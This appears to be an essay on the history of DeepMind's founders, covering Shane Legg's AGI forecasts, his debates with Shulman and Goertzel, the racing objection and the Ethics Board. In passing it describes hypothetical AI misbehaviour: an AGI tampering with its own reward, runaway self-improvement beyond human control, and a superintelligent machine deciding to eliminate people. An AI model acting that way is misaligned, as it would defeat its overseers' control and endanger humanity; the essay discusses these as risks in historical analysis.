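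This time he also tried to put numbers on his uncertainty. He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but his mean estimate was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90 per cent sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In June 2011 he told an interviewer that there was a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that his prediction had not changed, and described it as a log-normal curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028.

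A log-normal curve has a long tail of late dates, and its mode and mean determine the rest of its shape. Here the mode is 14 years after 2011 and the mean is 17 years after. The mean divided by the mode equals e^(1.5σ²), where σ measures the spread, so σ is about 0.36. The median is 14 × e^(σ²), or about 15.9 years, which gives 2027. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.645σ), or about 1.8, gives the 5 and 95 per cent points, at roughly 9 and 29 years.

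| Forecast | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2009 | 2018 | | | | 2036 |
| Legg, June 2011 | | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | |
| Legg, December 2011 (calculated) | 2020 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 | 2040 |
| AGI-09 attendees | | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | |

The first row assumes that Legg left a 5 per cent chance on either side of his range. His range from 2009 covers about 88 per cent of the later curve, so those two forecasts agree well. His answers from June 2011 don't fit the curve, because they give a 10 per cent chance that AGI comes after 2050, while the curve gives less than 1 per cent. Both forecasts assumed no war or similar disaster, so that cannot explain the difference. Legg's estimate of the most likely date stayed steady, but he seems to have been much less sure how wrong it might be.

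The last row comes from a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median dates for a machine that could pass the Turing test by conversing like a human. AI Impacts notes that people at such conferences are probably more optimistic than most experts, but their 50 per cent date was still 12 years later than Legg's.

In the comments under the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, who wrote about the risks of AI, objected to Legg's confidence. He argued that equally clever and well-informed people did not seem to share Legg's dates, and that Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement before he could be 90 per cent sure of an 18-year window. Legg answered that very few people followed all three of neuroscience, AGI and computing trends, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that he might have picked a biased sample.

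Shulman then said that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He added that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI, because the work he had seen was shaky and speculative. When Shulman asked how much he had seen, Legg admitted that it wasn't a lot. This was a poor answer because Shulman had asked why an expert disagreed, and Legg dismissed the expert's field without knowing it well.

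### How the plan and the forecast turned out

Machine learning produced a substitute for much of what the cortex does, roughly on Legg's schedule. By the end of 2019, neural networks could recognise objects in photographs and write passable paragraphs. But the methods he had listed played little part. Today's large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, on an enormous scale. The main idea they take from neuroscience is the artificial neural network, which dates from the 1940s. Research into how the brain gets from perception to concepts contributed very little to them.

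Legg's thesis was a better guide. He told Patel that language models fit what he had written in 2008, because a sufficiently good predictor of sequences needs only search and a reward signal to become a general agent. He was speaking with hindsight, but AIXI does have this structure, and the thesis has a chapter on prediction.

DeepMind's co-founder had based his forecast for human-level AI on the growth of computing power, but the company was slow to act on it. LessWrong's *Book review* quotes Mallaby's account of Hassabis and his colleagues disparaging OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer adds that DeepMind underestimated the gains from scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while.

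The founders' confidence in reinforcement learning was better justified. DeepMind used it in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go in 2016, and AI companies now use it to train language models to reason through long problems. Legg has also continued to compare AI with the brain to see what is missing. In 2023 he compared the text in a language model's context window to working memory, and the model's trained connections to the cortex. He thought models lacked anything like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day.

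In December 2011, Legg also said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This would be a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, separate programs could do most of these things, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind came close in 2022 with Gato, a single network that played video games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm, but could not process audio.

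It is too early to judge the main forecast. Legg's curve gives a 43 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2026, so he would not be wrong if it took a few more years. Recent events favour his forecast. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis told an audience there in June 2026 that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

Shulman's objection is still reasonable, because one good guess cannot show that Legg was justified in being 90 per cent sure. Legg was about right on the trend in computing power but wrong about which algorithms would use it. A forecaster with the same reasons could easily have been wrong by ten years.

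Legg has barely changed his forecast date since. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In 2009 he had predicted only "roughly human level AGI", and that sceptics would deny it had arrived. He now proposes to settle that argument by giving a system a broad set of tests of ordinary human abilities. If it passed, teams with full access to its workings would spend months looking for something that people can typically do and it cannot.

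## What the founders said about the danger of AGI

Legg thought human-level AI was likely to arrive in the 2020s, which would leave little time to make it safe. Between 2008 and 2011 he discussed the danger in his thesis, on his blog, in a public talk and in an interview. Far less survives from Hassabis and Suleyman, whose early views are known almost entirely from what they and others said later.

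### The last pages of the thesis

Legg ended his thesis with a section called "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" He had just argued that machines could become far more intelligent than people. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a supercomputer of the time could draw 10 megawatts. Signals travel about 4 million times as fast in a microchip as along a nerve fibre. Legg considered several ways to build such a machine, including scaling down AIXI, simulating the cortex and evolving programs. He couldn't say whether any of them would work, but he thought it was "not obvious that they will all fail".

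Legg thought even a small chance of superintelligence justified preparing for it. He expected that once somebody had demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, somebody would soon build a much more powerful one. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Legg wanted people to prepare well before AGI looked imminent, because societies settle ethical questions slowly. They debated racial and sexual equality for centuries, and many places still don't accept it.

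Legg wrote little in the section about why a superintelligent machine would do harm. He cited Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but found it too pessimistic and suggested that power amplifies intention. This fits his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which does not require the goals to be good. He did not discuss how a machine might end up with bad goals.

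He referred readers to the Singularity Institute for that, calling it perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI. He noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. Legg was on good terms with the institute, whose Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize, but he soon disagreed with its strategy.

### One horse or several

The institute used the name "Friendly AI" for AI designed to stay safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky had described the goals and mental architecture such an AI would need. As Legg understood its position in 2009, the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only a single coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, had any hope of producing something safe.

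In August 2009 Legg wrote a blog post about how to fund safe AGI. He compared the institute's plan to betting on a single, highly constrained horse, and thought it would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. When one team started to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

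For the plan to work, the parent organisation has to recognise serious progress early enough to act on it and have enough of a lead over outsiders to spend time on safety. Legg seems to assume both in his post.

Legg never set up the parent organisation, and instead helped to run one of the projects competing to build AGI. Replying to a commenter on *The Teenies*, a January 2010 blog post of predictions for the coming decade, he said that he and "a few colleagues" were looking for funding. He thought venture capitalists were the wrong people to ask first, given the nature of the project, but a venture capital firm eventually provided most of the money.

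### The Halloween Scenario

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. UKH+, a group interested in using technology to enhance human abilities, organised it. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of Legg's 43 slides, on which he imagined the state of AI in the early 2020s.

| What Legg expected by the early 2020s | What happened |
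|---|---|
| Desktop computers that perform 10^15 operations a second | A top gaming graphics card of 2022 managed under a tenth of that in standard arithmetic |
| Powerful algorithms based on deep belief networks | Other kinds of deep network did the job |
| A fair understanding of reinforcement learning in the brain | The outline held up, but neuroscientists still argued about dopamine |
| Many groups working on brain-like AGI | Many groups were working on AGI, mostly with language models |
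| Access for the best groups to supercomputers that perform 10^18 operations a second | Correct, though mostly on private companies' machines |
| No practical theory of Friendly AI | Correct |

The nightmare comes from the jump in computing power. In his thesis Legg had roughly estimated that the human brain performs 10^16 operations a second. The desktop machines on his slide would perform a tenth of that and the supercomputers 100 times that. A group that got an almost human-level program working on a desktop could therefore move it to a machine 1000 times as fast, and superintelligence might appear suddenly, with nobody knowing how to control it. In practice the increase was more gradual because companies trained a series of increasingly large models, and they could study each one before building the next.

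Wood considered two responses. Researchers could switch from working on AGI to working on Friendly AI, but this would be very hard to arrange because they worked independently in many countries. People could also look for reasons to think AGI would take longer, which he considered reckless given the progress Legg had described. A reader added that probably nobody could create Friendly AI until they understood AGI, and by then it might be too late.

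Legg also gave a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit, where he worked. He mentioned the recent talk in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, but described only the part about computing power. He wrote that most AGI researchers he knew left the term "AGI" out of their papers for fear that colleagues would think them cranks. Because they couldn't admit to working on AGI, they were in no position to start a discussion of its dangers.

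### The interview of June 2011

Legg answered an interviewer's emailed questions about AI risk in June 2011, after DeepMind had raised its first round of funding. The introduction to the published interview presented him as a theorist and did not mention the company. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

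Legg gave his best-known answer when an interviewer asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. He replied that humanity would probably die out eventually, so it mattered whether this happened within a year of human-level AI or within a million years. For extinction within a year, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. The question assumed that somebody had already done AI badly, so his answer is not an estimate of the overall chance that AGI will kill everyone. That chance would be lower, unless he was certain that people would get it wrong.

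Legg expected the builders of a human-level system to scale it up themselves before it could start to improve itself. After that, progress might be very fast, or each gain in intelligence might be harder than the last. If a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, he thought it would do so efficiently, so prolonged suffering was unlikely.

The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and he did not see how they could make something safe without knowing what it was. He granted that some theoretical questions were worth studying in advance, but expected abstract analysis to be very shaky.

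One reader objected that understanding AGI is different from building it. The reader argued that researchers could study a family of designs, establish that they were safe, and only then build one. Legg's thesis gives this objection some support, since he foresaw that an AGI might tamper with its own reward without having a working AGI to study.

He thought the world should spend much more on reducing the risk. He saw the main obstacle as cultural, and expected few people to study the subject seriously until they believed human-level AI would arrive within their own lifetimes. He thought their waking up to the risk could also be dangerous, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

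### Why a worried person might build AGI

Together these documents amount to an argument for starting a company like DeepMind, although none of them contains the whole of it:

1. Somebody will probably build AGI in the next few decades, whoever else stays out.
2. AGI could cause human extinction.
3. Nobody will have a general theory of how to make it safe by then.
4. Most useful safety work needs a concrete design to study.
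5. People who worry about AGI should therefore help to build it, so that they have the leading design in their hands when that work becomes possible.

The claim that a concrete design was needed has held up fairly well. In 2017 Legg and other researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained a program to do what people wanted by having people repeatedly choose between two short clips of its behaviour. AI companies later used the method to make language models helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. Researchers probably could not have tested it without a working learning system. But the method is far from a guarantee of safety, and it also helped turn language models into products, which brought more money into the race to build AGI.

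It's much less clear that AGI was coming regardless of what DeepMind did. In *The Teenies*, Legg predicted that more groups would start AGI projects, particularly from 2015 onwards. By that forecast, a company founded in 2010 would be several years ahead of most of the competition. It could affect when the others started, so Legg could not treat their arrival as fixed.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the builders who worry about AGI will stay ahead and be willing to slow down, because otherwise they have only added another competitor.

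### The objection about racing

*Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a post on LessWrong, roughly quantified this objection. Vicarious, another AGI startup, had just raised $15m from investors who included Thiel's Founders Fund. The writer supposed that this investment would prompt $450m of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that money paid for basic research, it would fund about 1500 person-years of work on making AI more capable, with no strong incentive to make it safe. The estimate was far too low. OpenAI alone announced pledges of $1bn when it launched in December 2015, and its founders were reacting largely to Google's ownership of DeepMind.

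Whether joining the race reduces the danger depends on how much a new company raises the chance that a careful group wins and how much its entry makes everyone hurry. Nobody could measure either effect in 2010. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if a careless group builds AGI first and 5 per cent if a careful group does. If a new careful company raises the chance of a careful winner by 20 percentage points, it cuts the risk by 0.2 × 45, or 9 points. If its entry also makes everyone hurry, and the hurry adds more than 9 points, the overall risk rises.

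Legg does not seem to have applied his worry about an arms race to his own company. In the 2011 interview he named large companies and governments as the likely racers. In January 2010 he had written that other AGI groups would not affect him much, since most would probably use methods he expected to fail, although rival groups had been the source of the nightmare ten weeks earlier, on Halloween.

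Legg also told the interviewer that AGI would be close when a machine could learn a wide range of games from what it saw and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind was working towards that milestone. In December 2013 it showed a program that learned several Atari games from the pixels on the screen, though it had to learn each game from scratch. This result helped to persuade Google that DeepMind's approach worked, and Google bought the company the next month.

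### The Scary Idea

The Singularity Institute had a different reason to reject Legg's plan. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project at the last moment with results that would make its AI safe. He thought safety had to shape the project from the start. Legg could reply that under his plan the people who cared about safety would own the project and would not have to persuade anyone to let them in. But they would still be adding most of the safety to a design they had chosen because it worked.

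Ben Goertzel, Legg's old employer at Webmind, disputed the institute's view, though he had been its director of research and was still an adviser. After the institute's supporters filled the comments on his blog with hopes that his AGI project would fail, Goertzel replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that he had never seen a clear argument for their position and would have to reconstruct it himself.

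In his version, very few possible minds would be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that got them only approximately right would soon drift away from them. An AGI above a certain level would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop. An AGI without a proof of safety would therefore very likely wipe out humanity.

Goertzel found the claim about possible minds plausible but doubted the rest. Human values had changed throughout history and seemed robust to him. He thought a system could begin runaway self-improvement, but only after it had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He was more worried that malicious people would misuse early AGIs.

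He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI safe. A proof would have to assume that current physics is correct and would need a mathematical definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He had sketched one design that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power. He proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot servants, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to superintelligence, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

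This is close to Legg's chicken-and-egg answer, and Goertzel was right that the institute had no practical way to prove an AGI safe. But he demanded an argument that disaster was likely, while Legg's thesis needed only a small chance of it. Goertzel also wanted humanity to consider a pause once it had learned enough from early systems, but that option was worth very little if, as he wrote in the same post, the human race would never voluntarily halt technological progress.

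Legg agreed with Goertzel about method but was much closer to Yudkowsky about the danger. This combination was uncomfortable because it meant building what he considered the greatest risk of the century to find out how to make it safe.

### Hassabis and Suleyman

Hassabis seems to have preferred that a single team develop AGI. LessWrong's *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis was never part of the "Singularity crowd" but shared its belief that a "singleton", a single project controlling the technology, offered the best chance of safe AI. Mallaby compares the secluded research centre that Hassabis imagined to the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and to the secret space station in the novel *Ender's Game*.

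Hassabis's idea is close to the one-horse strategy that Legg had criticised, although Hassabis did not require a proof of safety before building anything. It would work only if the best researchers joined the same project or stayed out of the field. Mallaby does not date the idea in the quoted passage, so Hassabis may not have held it in 2010. Hodson's account of Hassabis's Summit talk in August 2010 includes nothing about danger, but the talk was about neuroscience.

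Suleyman worried about the technology's effects on society as well as the risk of extinction. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said he had felt like "the weirdo in the corner" throughout his career for raising concerns.

He is also the only person to have described safety wording in the company's first business plan. He told the podcast Masters of Scale that the founders took a 25-page plan to Silicon Valley in the summer of 2010, and that its strapline was to build artificial general intelligence "ethically and safely". Hassabis remembers the plan differently. In June 2026, he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that its first step was to solve intelligence and its second was to use it to solve everything else, and that people were quite confused.

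A 25-page plan could have included both. But each man remembers the part closest to his own later interests, and Suleyman was speaking after AI safety had become a public issue. One point in favour of his version is that a promise of safety would have been an odd way to win over an investor as impatient for AGI as Thiel, so if the plan did contain one, the founders probably meant it.

Legg continued to raise the subject inside the company. In a 2023 profile in TIME, he said that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". Many found it "completely bonkers". Legg explained that he wanted to know how comfortable applicants were with ideas far beyond the current technology, so an applicant could impress him without caring much about safety. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said that her conversations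 with Legg had led her to worry about her children's future.

### The terms of the sale

The founders' concern had led to a legal agreement by the time Google bought DeepMind. Hodson reports that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the previous year. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind created. One anonymous source told him that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of that technology, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it, and the members' names remained secret.

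According to LessWrong's *Book review*, Suleyman had pushed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board. The reviewer also describes a 2015 meeting of a DeepMind safety board at Musk's company SpaceX, though it is unclear whether this was the Ethics Board that Hodson describes. Hassabis had invited Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in good faith. They listened to DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year both were backing OpenAI.
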